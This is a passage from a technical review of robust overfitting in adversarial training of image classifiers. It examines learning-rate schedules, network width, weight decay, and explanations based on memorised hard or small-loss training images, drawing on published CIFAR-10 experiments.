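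Readers need both the best and the final error, because the difference between them doesn't show how robust a method is. A method whose best and final errors are both 50% has no robust overfitting, but it is worse than one whose error rises from 46% to 49%. Many later remedies mainly narrow this difference. A lower final error is an improvement over early stopping only if it is also below the best error of ordinary adversarial training.

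Leaderboards provide less information. Croce and colleagues evaluate one submitted network per entry and list its architecture and any extra training data, but their standard entry has no field for how the submitters chose the checkpoint. A high rank therefore does not show whether the method would have stayed robust if training had continued.

The distinction between best and final checkpoints was still in use in 2026. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) compared 60 networks (six training methods with ten random seeds each), taking each network at its epoch of peak robust accuracy. They chose the peak so that late overfitting would not distort their count of training images that every network got wrong. They also trained new networks to imitate the outputs of a teacher checkpoint. A teacher from the best epoch reduced robust overfitting in the new network,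 while one from the last epoch made it worse. One paper cannot establish how common the practice was in 2025 and 2026.

### What early stopping leaves unsolved

Early stopping preserves the lowest error that a run reaches but cannot reduce that error. The ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen by validation still misclassified almost half of the attacked test images.

It also leaves a robust generalisation gap, which was already 4.5 points at the best checkpoint in the ResNet-18 log.

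Early stopping can also reduce clean accuracy. In the main CIFAR-10 run, keeping the best checkpoint raised clean error by only half a point, which most users would accept. The choice is less obvious in the ResNet-18 log. Between epochs 105 and 120, clean error fell by 2.2 points while robust error rose by 2.1, so someone who cared equally about both might keep the network from epoch 120. By epoch 149, both errors were higher than at epoch 120.

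With very little data, adversarial training may be less robust than ordinary training even with early stopping. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes experiments with 20 training images from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, and an attack that changes the lighting. Early stopping narrowed the difference between the two methods, but with both stopped early, adversarial training still had an average robust error of 33.5%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary training.

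## Learning-rate schedules, long training and network size

In the main CIFAR-10 run, robust test error reached its minimum just after the first reduction in the learning rate, then rose until training ended. Rice and colleagues tested whether a gentler or better-timed reduction would prevent the rise and make early stopping unnecessary. They also trained much wider networks, but robust overfitting persisted in almost every run. Later experiments with runs of about 1,000 epochs showed that the error can eventually fall again, so the rise may be temporary.

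### Five schedules

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five learning-rate schedules common in deep learning. The last column of the table, calculated from the schedules' definitions, gives the number of epochs each schedule spends between rates of 0.05 and 0.01 as the rate falls.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Total epochs | Epochs between 0.05 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, then 0.01 after epoch 100 and 0.001 after epoch 150 | 200 | 0 |
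| Multiple decay | 0.1, then 0.01 lower every 50 epochs, ending at 0.01 | 500 | 200 |
| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight line down to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 | 200 | 22 |
| Cyclic | A straight line up from 0 to 0.2 at epoch 80, then a straight line down to 0 | 200 | 24 |
| Cosine | 0.05 × (1 + cos(πt/200)) at epoch t, which falls from 0.1 to 0 | 200 | 59 |

The four alternatives to the piecewise schedule produced smoother error curves, but the networks still overfitted. Each alternative's best checkpoint was also less robust than the piecewise schedule's, so early stopping would preserve less robustness with these gentler schedules. The multiple-decay run took two and a half times as long.

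A likely reason is that lowering the learning rate reduces robust test error quickly but causes overfitting more slowly. In the ResNet-18 log described earlier, robust test error fell by seven points within six epochs of the rate drop, while the later rise took more than forty epochs. A sudden drop therefore produces nearly all of the improvement before much overfitting occurs. Under a gradual schedule, the network is already overfitting while a lower rate could still improve it, so the two effects partly cancel and the lowest error reached is higher.

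Rice and colleagues concluded that the best performance depends on a single, sudden change in the learning rate. Their evidence is limited because they tried only one version of each alternative schedule, apart from a longer cyclic run, and presented the differences as curves rather than numbers. Their finding that every schedule led to overfitting is more reliable because it doesn't depend on small differences between runs.

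### Tuning the drop

They then tuned the piecewise schedule to find the lowest robust test error it could reach. They started with a schedule that drops the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after epoch 100, and varied one setting at a time. They left out the final 50 epochs at 0.001 because most of the damage happens soon after the first drop. The table gives the lowest robust test error in each run, in per cent.

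| Setting | Results |
|---|---|
| Epoch of the drop | 60: 47.4; 70: 47.3; 80: 46.9; 90: 47.3; 100: 46.7 |
| Rate before the drop | 0.06: 47.4; 0.08: 46.7; 0.1: 46.7; 0.3: 48.7; 0.5: 51.0 |
| Rate after the drop | 0.006: 46.0; 0.008: 46.1; 0.01: 46.7; 0.03: 47.8; 0.05: 49.3 |

The timing of the learning-rate drop made little difference. Dropping the rate after epoch 60 instead of epoch 100 lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, not much more than the half-point sampling error on 10,000 test images. This fits the ResNet-18 log, in which the network had almost stopped improving well before the rate fell.

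The rate after the drop mattered more. The best error fell steadily from 49.3% to 46.0% as this rate decreased from 0.05 to 0.006. A larger drop was not always better, though. Among runs with different starting rates, the largest drop in the table, fiftyfold from 0.5 to 0.01, gave the worst result, 51.0%. A high starting rate seems to leave the network in a poor state that a short period at a low rate cannot correct.

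Tuning improved the best checkpoint by 0.7 points according to these figures, although the paper's text gives the gain as 0.5. Either gain is small, given that it comes from a single run and the checkpoint was selected on the test set. Rice and colleagues reported that robust overfitting still occurred in the tuned runs, so early stopping was still needed.

### No universal threshold for the learning rate

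Rice and colleagues explained the early rise on SVHN by proposing that robust overfitting starts once the learning rate is below a threshold, and that the starting rate of 0.01 was already below it. On this view, learning-rate decay matters on CIFAR-10 only because it lowers the rate past this threshold.

The tuning runs suggest that any such threshold must be much higher than 0.01 on CIFAR-10. One of the runs that overfitted still had a learning rate of 0.05 after the drop, five times the starting rate on SVHN.

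A network can overfit at an even higher constant rate if training lasts long enough. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a fixed rate of 0.1, and its robust test error rose. The ResNet-18 in the earlier log had barely overfitted during 100 epochs at the same rate. No single learning rate therefore separates safe training from overfitting. The two runs differed in network, length and weight decay, so comparing them doesn't show which of these caused the rise.

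Learning-rate decay often brings on robust overfitting quickly. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang attribute the decline in robustness after a decay to loss curvature that keeps growing as training continues.

### When a short cycle ends near its best point

The cyclic schedule was a partial exception, since the best checkpoint in the 200-epoch run came near the end of training. This may be because the learning rate falls below 0.01 only in the last six epochs, which leaves little time for overfitting at low rates. When Rice and colleagues lengthened the cycle to 300 epochs, the curve had a similar shape, but both the best and the final error were higher.

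A much shorter learning-rate cycle worked better with FGSM training, which uses a single-step attack. Rice and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.2, and the final network had a robust error of 53.2%. The best checkpoint of their 200-epoch piecewise run had a robust error of 53.7%, so the short run matched it without having to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

This works only if the number of epochs is right. With too few, the network is undertrained, and with too many, it overfits. Choosing the length of the cycle is therefore a form of early stopping, with the stopping point chosen before training instead of during it. Finding the right length for a new dataset would take several trial runs, whereas a validation set can identify a good checkpoint within one run.

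### Wider networks

According to classical statistics, a smaller network should overfit less because it has less capacity to fit peculiarities of the training images. Rice and colleagues tested this with 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer, and doubling it roughly quadruples the number of weights because a convolutional layer connects every input channel to every output channel. Dong and colleagues counted 9.13 million parameters at a width factor of 5, which implies about 37 million at 10 and 146 million at 20.

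The table gives results for the two largest widths and for the ordinary adversarial training runs that Dong and colleagues used as baselines for their method. The baseline runs lasted 160 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold after epochs 80 and 120. All figures are robust test errors on CIFAR-10 in per cent, except the rise, which is in percentage points. The two sets of results used different attacks, so only comparisons within each set are meaningful.

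| Source and test attack | Network | Best | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, ten-step PGD | 28 layers, width 10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| Rice and colleagues, ten-step PGD | 28 layers, width 20 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |
| Dong and colleagues, AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | 52.65 | 58.58 | 5.93 |
| Dong and colleagues, AutoAttack | 28 layers, width 5 | 50.15 | 57.11 | 6.96 |
| Dong and colleagues, AutoAttack | 34 layers, width 10 | 47.71 | 53.96 | 6.25 |

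Larger Wide ResNets had lower robust error at both the best and the final checkpoint, under AutoAttack as well as PGD. The rise in robust error from the best checkpoint to the final one changed much less with network size, and not in a consistent direction, so making a network bigger improves robustness but does not prevent robust overfitting.

Early stopping also helped more than making the network larger. The network with width 10 had an error of 43.2% at its best checkpoint, while the network with width 20, which has four times as many weights, had an error of 48.8% at the end of training. In the AutoAttack results, even the small ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint beat the 34-layer network at the end of training.

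As the networks grew wider, the final robust test error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Rice and colleagues put the peak at a width factor of 5, beyond which the error kept falling. In ordinary training, such a peak usually appears when a network is just large enough to fit the training data. Here it appeared well before the networks could classify all the attacked training images correctly.

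The peak may depend on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that the network applies to the output of each unit. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that double descent does not occur in adversarially trained models whose activation functions have low curvature, meaning that their slope changes only gradually.

### Why size and training time are different kinds of complexity

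Longer training and greater width both let a network fit its training data more closely, so it is tempting to treat them as two ways of increasing one quantity. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, gave this quantity a precise definition. The effective model complexity of a training procedure T is the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n random examples ≤ τ }

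Here τ is a small tolerance, which they set at 0.1. The procedure includes the network, the optimiser and the number of epochs, so widening the network or training it longer increases the procedure's effective complexity.

They hypothesised that more complexity lowers test error when EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may lower or raise it when the two are close. Their intuition is that a network that can only just fit the data has essentially one way to do so, and fitting every noisy label distorts what it learns. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one in which the noisy labels do less damage.

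The hypothesis matched their experiments on ordinary training. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. As training went on, test error fell steadily for small networks and fell and then rose for medium ones. For large networks it fell, rose and fell again, which they called epoch-wise double descent. But in their summary of results, they report this second fall only in runs with wrong labels.

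Nakkiran and colleagues also ran adversarial training, but only to study the effect of width. They trained ResNet-18s on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with their original labels, using ten-step PGD with ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1.0. They trained for 400 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, then another 400 at 0.01. Robust test error had a prominent peak at intermediate widths, even without added label noise. Because the experiment compares networks of different sizes after the same number of epochs, it cannot show whether robust error falls again later in a run, although it is sometimes read as evidence about longer training.

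Robust overfitting starts early in training, which makes it hard to explain with a single measure of complexity. In the ResNet-18 log, robust test error began to rise when robust training error was still about 42%, and that error was still 34% at the end of training. Both figures are well above the tolerance of 10%, so the network was far from fitting its attacked training images. If the complexity measure is defined with robust error instead of ordinary error, the hypothesis predicts that further training would have helped.

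The second problem comes from comparing the two largest widths. Suppose that robust test error depended only on complexity, and that complexity grew continuously with both width and training time. The network with width 20 would then end training more complex than the one with width 10, after passing through every level of complexity the narrower network had reached. Its error would therefore have to be 43.2% at one point, rise to 51.4%, and then fall to 48.8% by the end of training.

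Rice and colleagues reported no late fall of this kind. In their runs, longer training reduced robustness at every width, while greater width improved it. They concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena that can occur in the same network. Describing these results requires at least two variables, although this conclusion covers only runs of a few hundred epochs.

### Runs of a thousand epochs

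Dong and colleagues asked what happens when adversarial training continues for much longer. They trained 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay. They included networks narrower than the standard design to cover a wide range of sizes.

For the network with width 5, robust test error fell, rose and eventually fell again. For a medium-sized network it only fell and then rose, and for a small one it fell throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues had found the same three patterns in ordinary training with wrong labels. Dong and colleagues therefore argued that robust overfitting is the early part of epoch-wise double descent, and that earlier researchers had missed the rest because they stopped training too soon. They attributed robust overfitting to labels that no longer fit the images after an attack.

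The second fall also appeared with other networks, but came later in VGG-11, an older design without shortcut connections. It also appeared in 1,000-epoch runs with cyclic and cosine schedules, but not with a piecewise schedule that reduced the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 500. Dong and colleagues suggested that the very low rate late in that run might have delayed the fall.

The sum of the learning rate over all epochs roughly indicates how far each schedule can move the weights. This total is 100 for the constant and cyclic schedules, 50 for the cosine schedule and 14.5 for the piecewise one. It is about 10.6 for the 200-epoch piecewise schedule of Rice and colleagues, and 27.5 for their 500-epoch run. If the second fall depends on this total, none of their runs came close to reaching that fall. The measure is crude because it ignores the direction of the updates, but it fits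 the suggestion that the piecewise run had not gone far enough.

These results weaken the argument that training time and network size must be separate kinds of complexity, because the late fall that seemed to be missing does occur in some settings. They don't fully restore the simpler account, in which both variables contribute to one quantity. If that account were right, wider networks should reach the peak and begin their second fall earlier. The difference between the medium and large networks is consistent with this, but a proper test would measure the epoch of the peak at many widths under one schedule.

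The second fall matters to someone who wants a robust network mainly if it goes below the first minimum. Dong and colleagues plot the fall but give no number for its size, so the result is evidence of a change in direction rather than of a better final network. The timing is also unclear, because they place the fall "after 1,000 epochs" but their default run lasted exactly 1,000. They measured it with ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, and a stronger attack might show a smaller recovery.

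Runs of intermediate length give no reason to continue past the best checkpoint. In the 400-epoch runs without generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the error had still not returned to its minimum more than 300 epochs after that checkpoint. Training this long on large sets of generated images is different because the network has far more than 50,000 images to learn from. On the original images alone, a 1,000-epoch run takes five times as much computation as a standard one, and early stopping is still the better-supported choice.

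### Ordinary weight decay

Weight decay, another standard setting, might also be expected to control overfitting. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each update multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ before applying the gradient step. At the usual values of η = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, this factor is 0.99995. The shrinkage is tiny in one update but adds up over tens of thousands of updates.

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with six strengths of weight decay, from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5. Robust overfitting occurred at strengths up to about 0.1. Above that, robust test error no longer rose as training continued and the robust generalisation gap disappeared, but only because the network could no longer fit even the training images well. Its final robust test error was also worse.

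The paper's text gives the best weight decay setting as 5 × 10⁻², but a figure caption gives it as 5 × 10⁻³. The paper also reports the final robust error as 55.2% in one table and 51.4% in another. Both tables give a best error of 46.4%, close to the 46.7% that ordinary training reached at its best checkpoint. The discrepancy in final error changes how much the error rose from best to final, but weight decay alone did worse than early stopping with either figure.

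Increasing weight decay doesn't always reduce test error steadily either. Nakkiran and colleagues varied weight decay from 0 to 0.1 in ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Weakening it had much the same effect as widening the network, in that test error could rise and then fall. They didn't repeat the experiment with adversarial training, and some of their runs were unstable.

Dong and colleagues' runs with a constant learning rate used no weight decay and still overfitted. Robust overfitting also occurred at the usual weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the intermediate value of 2 × 10⁻⁴ used by Mądry and colleagues probably offered no protection.

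The absence of weight decay may, however, help explain why robust error rose at a constant learning rate of 0.1. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before this step leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but an update of a given size then changes those predictions less. Weight decay normally keeps the weights small. Without it they tend to grow, so a constant learning rate can have the same effect as one that gradually falls. Training the same network at 0.1 with and without weight decay, for the same number of epochs, would show whether this effective fall in the learning rate was responsible.

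## Memorised examples and mismatched labels

The learning-rate schedule affects when robust test error starts to rise, but it doesn't show what the network is learning at that point. Several research groups have looked for the cause of the rise in the training images and their labels. They agree that robustness falls when the network fits certain images late in training, but they disagree about which images these are and why fitting them does harm.

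### Training on random labels

A network can fit its training images by robust memorisation, which means classifying the neighbourhood of each image correctly by features peculiar to that image. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested whether networks have the capacity to do this for a whole dataset. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's training images with random ones, so that no general pattern linked an image to its label. (Yinpeng Dong, who led this work, is not the Chengyu Dong whose group ran the thousand-epoch experiments.)

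With true labels, Wide ResNets reached almost zero robust training error under both PGD and TRADES training. With random labels, PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES reached a robust training error of 0.45%. The TRADES network's clean test error was 90%, equal to random guessing among ten classes. Since the same kind of network could memorise the random labels under TRADES, a lack of capacity cannot explain why PGD training failed.

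Yinpeng Dong and colleagues concluded that common regularisers do not significantly affect this ability to memorise, but the effect appears larger in their own results. Robust training error on the random labels was 30.4% when they combined weight decay with random cropping and flipping of the images.

They traced the failure of PGD training to unstable gradients. A small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a different part of the allowed region, which abruptly changes the gradient of the attacked loss. Suppose attacking an image changes the gradient by at most εK, where K is a constant. Between two nearby settings of the weights, the attacked gradient can then change by up to 2εK more than the clean gradient, because the attack can shift the gradients at the two settings in opposite directions. This upper limit shows only that instability is possible, but instability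 also appeared in measurements on an untrained network, where small random changes to the weights altered the PGD gradient much more abruptly than the TRADES gradient.

TRADES can fit random labels because its loss includes a clean-image term. During the first 25 epochs, its clean training error fell while its robust training error did not, so the network memorised the clean images first and their neighbourhoods later. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues confirmed this explanation by starting PGD training with mostly clean loss and gradually shifting the weight to the attacked loss. PGD training could then fit the random labels, which larger networks and different optimisers had not made possible.

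### One-hot labels on hard images

The random-label experiment shows what networks can memorise, but not that memorisation causes robust overfitting when the labels are correct. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues proposed a link through one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to one class and 0 to all others. Some images lie close to a boundary between classes, so a network's predictions for them should be uncertain under attack, but the training loss still falls as the network becomes more confident in the given label. In their explanation, the network memorises these hard images after the learning rate falls, and this reduces its robustness on test images.

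In support, they observed that robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation radius was small, and that the same training images were hard for different networks. They measured this agreement with Kendall's rank coefficient, the share of pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.85 for two networks with different random starts, which means that their rankings agreed on about 92% of pairs, and 0.78 for a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-18.

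The agreement shows that difficulty is largely a property of the images, but fitting an image that is hard for every network could still be harmless. The remedy tests more directly whether fitting such images does harm, because it interferes with the fitting.

That remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's output for each clean training image:

p ← 0.9p + 0.1f(x)

The training loss then includes a penalty on the squared distance between this average and the network's output for the attacked image. Suppose there are two classes and the average gives the correct one a probability of 0.5. Raising the network's probability for the attacked image from 0.5 to 0.95 would reduce the cross-entropy loss by 0.64 but add about 12 to the loss when the penalty has its full weight of 30. The network can still become more confident, but only slowly, as the average catches up.

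For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling reduced the rise in robust error under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.0. It also reduced the best robust error from 52.3% to 49.4%, but raised clean error by 1.4 points. The effect was smaller for a 34-layer Wide ResNet, where the rise under ten-step PGD fell from 6.3 points to 2.7. Slowing the growth of confidence helps, but the penalty applies to every image, so these results don't show that hard images caused the rise in robust error.

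### How an attack can make a correct label wrong

Wrong labels in a dataset are known to harm robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when a flexible network fits wrong labels in an artificial two-class problem based on handwritten digits, its error under attack rises sharply while its clean test error grows much more slowly. Chengyu Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial training creates wrong labels even when the original ones are correct, because the attack changes the image and the training algorithm keeps the old label.

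An image might have true class probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, while its dataset label gives cat a probability of 1. If an attack makes the image more ambiguous and moves the true probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, but the label stays the same, the chance that the label is wrong rises from 10% to 40%.

The table shows how the training loss and expected test loss change as the network becomes more confident that attacked images of this kind are cats. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the network's probability for cat. The expected test loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), because 40% of new images with these true probabilities are dogs.

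| Network's probability for cat | Training loss | Expected test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Moving from 0.60 to 0.99 lowers the network's training loss but almost triples the expected test loss. The test error on such images stays at 40%, since the network answers "cat" throughout. This fits the ResNet-18 log, in which robust test loss worsened more than robust test error, but it doesn't explain why the error rises at all. For the error to rise, fitting the wrong labels must also distort the network's answers to other images. For this step, Chengyu Dong and colleagues relied on earlier work on ordinary training, which found that label noise makes a trained network depend more heavily on its particular training sample.

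They measured the mismatch between the true probabilities before and after the attack by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. If an attack moved 100 such images in the same way, the original labels would be about 90 cats and 10 dogs, but the attacked images would really be about 60 cats and 40 dogs. At least 30 labels would therefore be wrong.

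### Radius and data quality

Chengyu Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on the share of wrong labels in an attacked training set:

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − sampling term

Here q is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned class (0.9 in the example). L limits how quickly this probability can change with the image. σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of the probability near the image. The sampling term shrinks as the dataset grows.

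The factor 1 − q appears because an ambiguous image must be some distance from the nearest image whose class is certain. The probability is flat at that nearest image, but with curvature of at least σₘ it gets steeper further away, so a perturbation of a given size changes it more. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.7 triples the first term. Raising ε also increases this term, so the account predicts more robust overfitting for large radii and for ambiguous images.

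The bound supports these predictions less strongly than it appears to. A rising lower bound doesn't imply that the actual share of wrong labels rises, and at large radii the ε² term makes the bound fall again. Nobody can check the assumptions about curvature on real photographs, because the true class probabilities are unknown. The bound also assumes an attacker who knows these probabilities. A second version for a trained network subtracts the network's error in estimating them, which makes the bound even looser.

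The experiments provide better evidence. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Chengyu Dong and colleagues found that robust overfitting depended on the radius as predicted. To vary data quality, they ranked the training images by the probability that a group of adversarially trained networks assigned to the correct class, and kept the highest-ranked images. Robust overfitting also depended on data quality as predicted. However, an image can rank highly because it is easy to classify for other reasons, so the result does not isolate the effect of mismatched labels.

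They also tested whether overfitting requires an attack that keeps adapting to the network. They used an adversarially trained network to attack 5,000 images once, then ran ordinary training on those fixed images. Test error still rose noticeably with a radius of 16/255, so overfitting does not require a constantly changing attack. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting, even with a radius of 80/255, so altering the images is not enough to cause it.

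These two controls fit the label account but leave another possibility open. An adversarial perturbation follows a network's gradient and may contain patterns that another network can learn. Gaussian noise contains no such patterns and also leaves the labels correct, so the comparison changes two things at once.

The remedy in this case is a better label for each attacked image. Chengyu Dong and colleagues first trained one network adversarially, then trained a second on a mixture of the first one's predictions and the original labels. This is a form of distillation. If the first network predicted (0.6, 0.4) for the example, whose original label was (1, 0), and its predictions had a weight of 0.8, the new label would be (0.68, 0.32). They chose the weight, and a second setting that controls how confident the predictions are, by minimising the loss on validation images.

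On CIFAR-10, these labels reduced the rise under AutoAttack from 5.93 points to 0.25. Fixed settings from earlier work left a rise of 2.43 points, so the exact softness of the labels matters. The method requires training an extra network first, and its settings correct the labels only on average, so the label for an individual image may still be poor.

### Training on easy and hard subsets

A more direct way to study hard images is to train on them alone. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, did this after ranking the training images by difficulty. They averaged the attacked loss L̄ of each image over all training epochs and compared it with that of a randomly chosen image x̃:

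d(x) = P(L̄(x) < L̄(x̃)) + ½P(L̄(x) = L̄(x̃))

The difficulty measure d is about 0.7 for an image with a lower average loss than 70% of the others, so it is close to 1 for the easiest images and close to 0 for the hardest. The easiest images in a class looked very similar to one another. The hardest were more varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled.

Liu and colleagues then trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest images, with the classes balanced in each subset. With PGD training at a radius of 8/255, robust test error did not rise for networks trained on the easiest images, but it did for those trained on random images. Networks trained on the hardest images overfitted most severely and never became robust. Ordinary training did not overfit severely on any subset, and it produced a useful classifier even from the hardest images.

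Because the three subsets were the same size, the amount of data cannot explain the differences. However, the subsets varied in more than difficulty, since the easy images were also less diverse and the hard subset probably contained more wrong labels. Hard images can still help. When Liu and colleagues added images in order of increasing difficulty, the extra data improved robustness, but only with early stopping.

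They also trained on the full dataset and tracked the loss on ten groups of images, ranked by difficulty. The loss fell first on the easiest group. Later, it fell fastest on harder groups, while robust test error rose. This timing is consistent with harm from hard images, but it is weak evidence on its own because many things change after the learning rate drops.

### What Liu and colleagues proved

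The first set of proofs concerns a linear classifier. Each class consists of several Gaussian clouds of points, and cloud k has its centre at distance r_k from the origin, with the two classes on opposite sides. A small r_k puts the classes close together and makes the points hard to classify. If the classifier trains until it converges on points from cloud l, its robust test error over all clouds is:

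R = Σₖ pₖΦ(r_k g(r_l) − ε)

Here pₖ is the share of test points from cloud k, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The function g increases with r_l, so training on easier points gives a lower robust error.

If a test cloud has r = 2, and g is 0.5 after training on hard points and 0.8 after training on easy ones, the errors without an attack are Φ(1.0) = 15.9% and Φ(1.6) = 5.5%. An attack with ε = 0.5 raises them to Φ(0.5) = 30.9% and Φ(1.1) = 13.6%, so the difference grows from about 10 percentage points to 17.

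A corollary states that this difference always grows with the radius ε under the theorem's conditions. In the formula, however, the difference starts to shrink once ε passes the midpoint of the two values, 1.3 in this example, so the corollary needs a limit on the radius. The theorem also describes only the end of training. It compares classifiers trained on different data and doesn't show that the error of one classifier first falls and then rises.

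A second theorem covers nonlinear models and comes closer to describing change during training. It gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. The bound increases as the model fits its attacked training data more closely, and it is also higher for more difficult data and larger attack radii. A large Lipschitz constant allows a small perturbation to change the output a lot, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

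Measuring this constant exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound. At a radius of 8/255, this bound was about 39 times higher after training on the hardest images than after training on the easiest, and it grew throughout training on every subset. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, although an upper bound can rise even when the true value does not change.

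Their remedies reduce the pressure to fit hard images. One weights each image by the probability that the network gives its true label under attack, so hard images count less. Another replaces the label with a mixture of the original and a running average of the network's outputs. They added each remedy to a form of adversarial training that saves computation by reusing perturbations from the previous epoch. Its published error under AutoAttack was 55.5%. The error was 53.9% with the weights and 48.8% with the mixed labels. Changing the labels helped far more than reducing the influence of hard images, which fits the mismatched-label explanation at least as well as the idea that hard images are harmful in themselves.

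### The case against small-loss examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They first compared training at several radii. Weak attacks caused no robust overfitting and left most training images with a small loss, while strong attacks caused overfitting and produced a mixture of small and large losses. To test whether the small-loss or the large-loss images were responsible, they removed each group in turn from the training of a ResNet-18 at a radius of 8/255.

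Removing images with a large loss around epoch 100, before overfitting began, did not prevent a significant rise in robust test error. Removing images with a small loss from the start of training eliminated the rise. Yu and colleagues then separated images whose loss was already small before the learning rate fell from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. They argued that as the network becomes more robust, the attack is too weak to challenge it on some images, and that continuing to fit those images does harm.

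Deleting the low-loss images would waste data, so minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) instead raises the loss of images that fall below a threshold. One version scales each such loss up to the threshold. The other perturbs the network's weights in the direction that increases the total loss of these images, then computes the update at the perturbed weights.

The threshold for CIFAR-10 was a cross-entropy loss of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of e^−1.5, or 22%, for the correct class. An image with that loss may well be misclassified. In the ResNet-18 log, even the average loss on attacked test images was below the threshold, at 1.23, at the best checkpoint. MLCAT therefore probably affects a large part of the training set after the learning rate drops, including images that few people would call easy.

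*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that, after the first drop in the learning rate, ordinary adversarial training brought more than 40% of training images to a loss below 0.5, a probability above 61% for the correct class. The weight-perturbing version of MLCAT kept the share to 20% at epoch 200.

The version that multiplies the loss shows that evaluating with PGD alone can mislead. On CIFAR-10, it almost eliminated the rise in robust error, and its error under 20-step PGD was 43.1%, compared with 47.7% for the best checkpoint of ordinary PGD training. Under AutoAttack, however, its error was 71.9%, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary network. Yu and colleagues attributed this to greater sensitivity to attacks that rescale the network's outputs, and said they had designed this version only to test their explanation. The weight-perturbing version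 lowered the best error under AutoAttack to 49.3%.

Yu and colleagues later separated the clean images from the perturbations added to them and attributed robust overfitting to the clean images.

### High confidence on clean images

Lin, Han and Yu (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, attributed overfitting in ordinary training, robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting to one behaviour, which they called over-memorisation. They observed that when a network over-memorises an attacked image, it tends to classify the clean version with high confidence as well. Their remedy either removes clean images with high-confidence predictions from training or alters them by data augmentation.

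Lin and colleagues reported that this reduced overfitting in several kinds of training. That is only modest evidence that the overfitting has the same cause in each, since early stopping also helps against different kinds of overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting, unlike robust overfitting, also depends on a weak training attack.

Lin and colleagues' rule and MLCAT may select different images, because a network could be highly confident on a clean image and still have a large loss on it under attack. In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, the final network classified 38% of test images correctly when they were clean but incorrectly when they were attacked.

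### Are hard examples and small-loss examples the same?

Liu and colleagues ranked images by their average loss over the whole run, whereas Yu and colleagues used the loss at a particular moment. The same image can therefore be hard in the ranking and small-loss at a given epoch. Suppose an image has an attacked loss of 2.5 for 100 epochs and 0.6 for the next 100. Its average loss is 1.55, which makes it harder than an image whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.3 and averages 0.65. Yet at epoch 150 its loss is well below MLCAT's threshold of 1.5. It belongs to the group that Yu and colleagues found most harmful, the images whose loss becomes small only after the learning rate drops.

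This reading also explains why a small loss is not harmful by itself. Liu and colleagues' easiest images caused no rise, and neither did weak attacks, under which most images had a small loss. The damage seems to depend on the loss falling from large to small, as one would expect if the network were memorising images that it could not classify by features they share with other images.

The two accounts still don't match completely. The hardest images may keep a large loss until the end of training. If so, Yu and colleagues' experiment, which removed images with small losses, would have left the hardest ones in the training set, yet overfitting disappeared. Moderately hard images may matter more than the hardest ones, but the experiment cannot establish this, because removing every image once its loss is small prevents the network from fitting any image closely. It shows that robust overfitting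 requires fitting late in training, but not which images are responsible.

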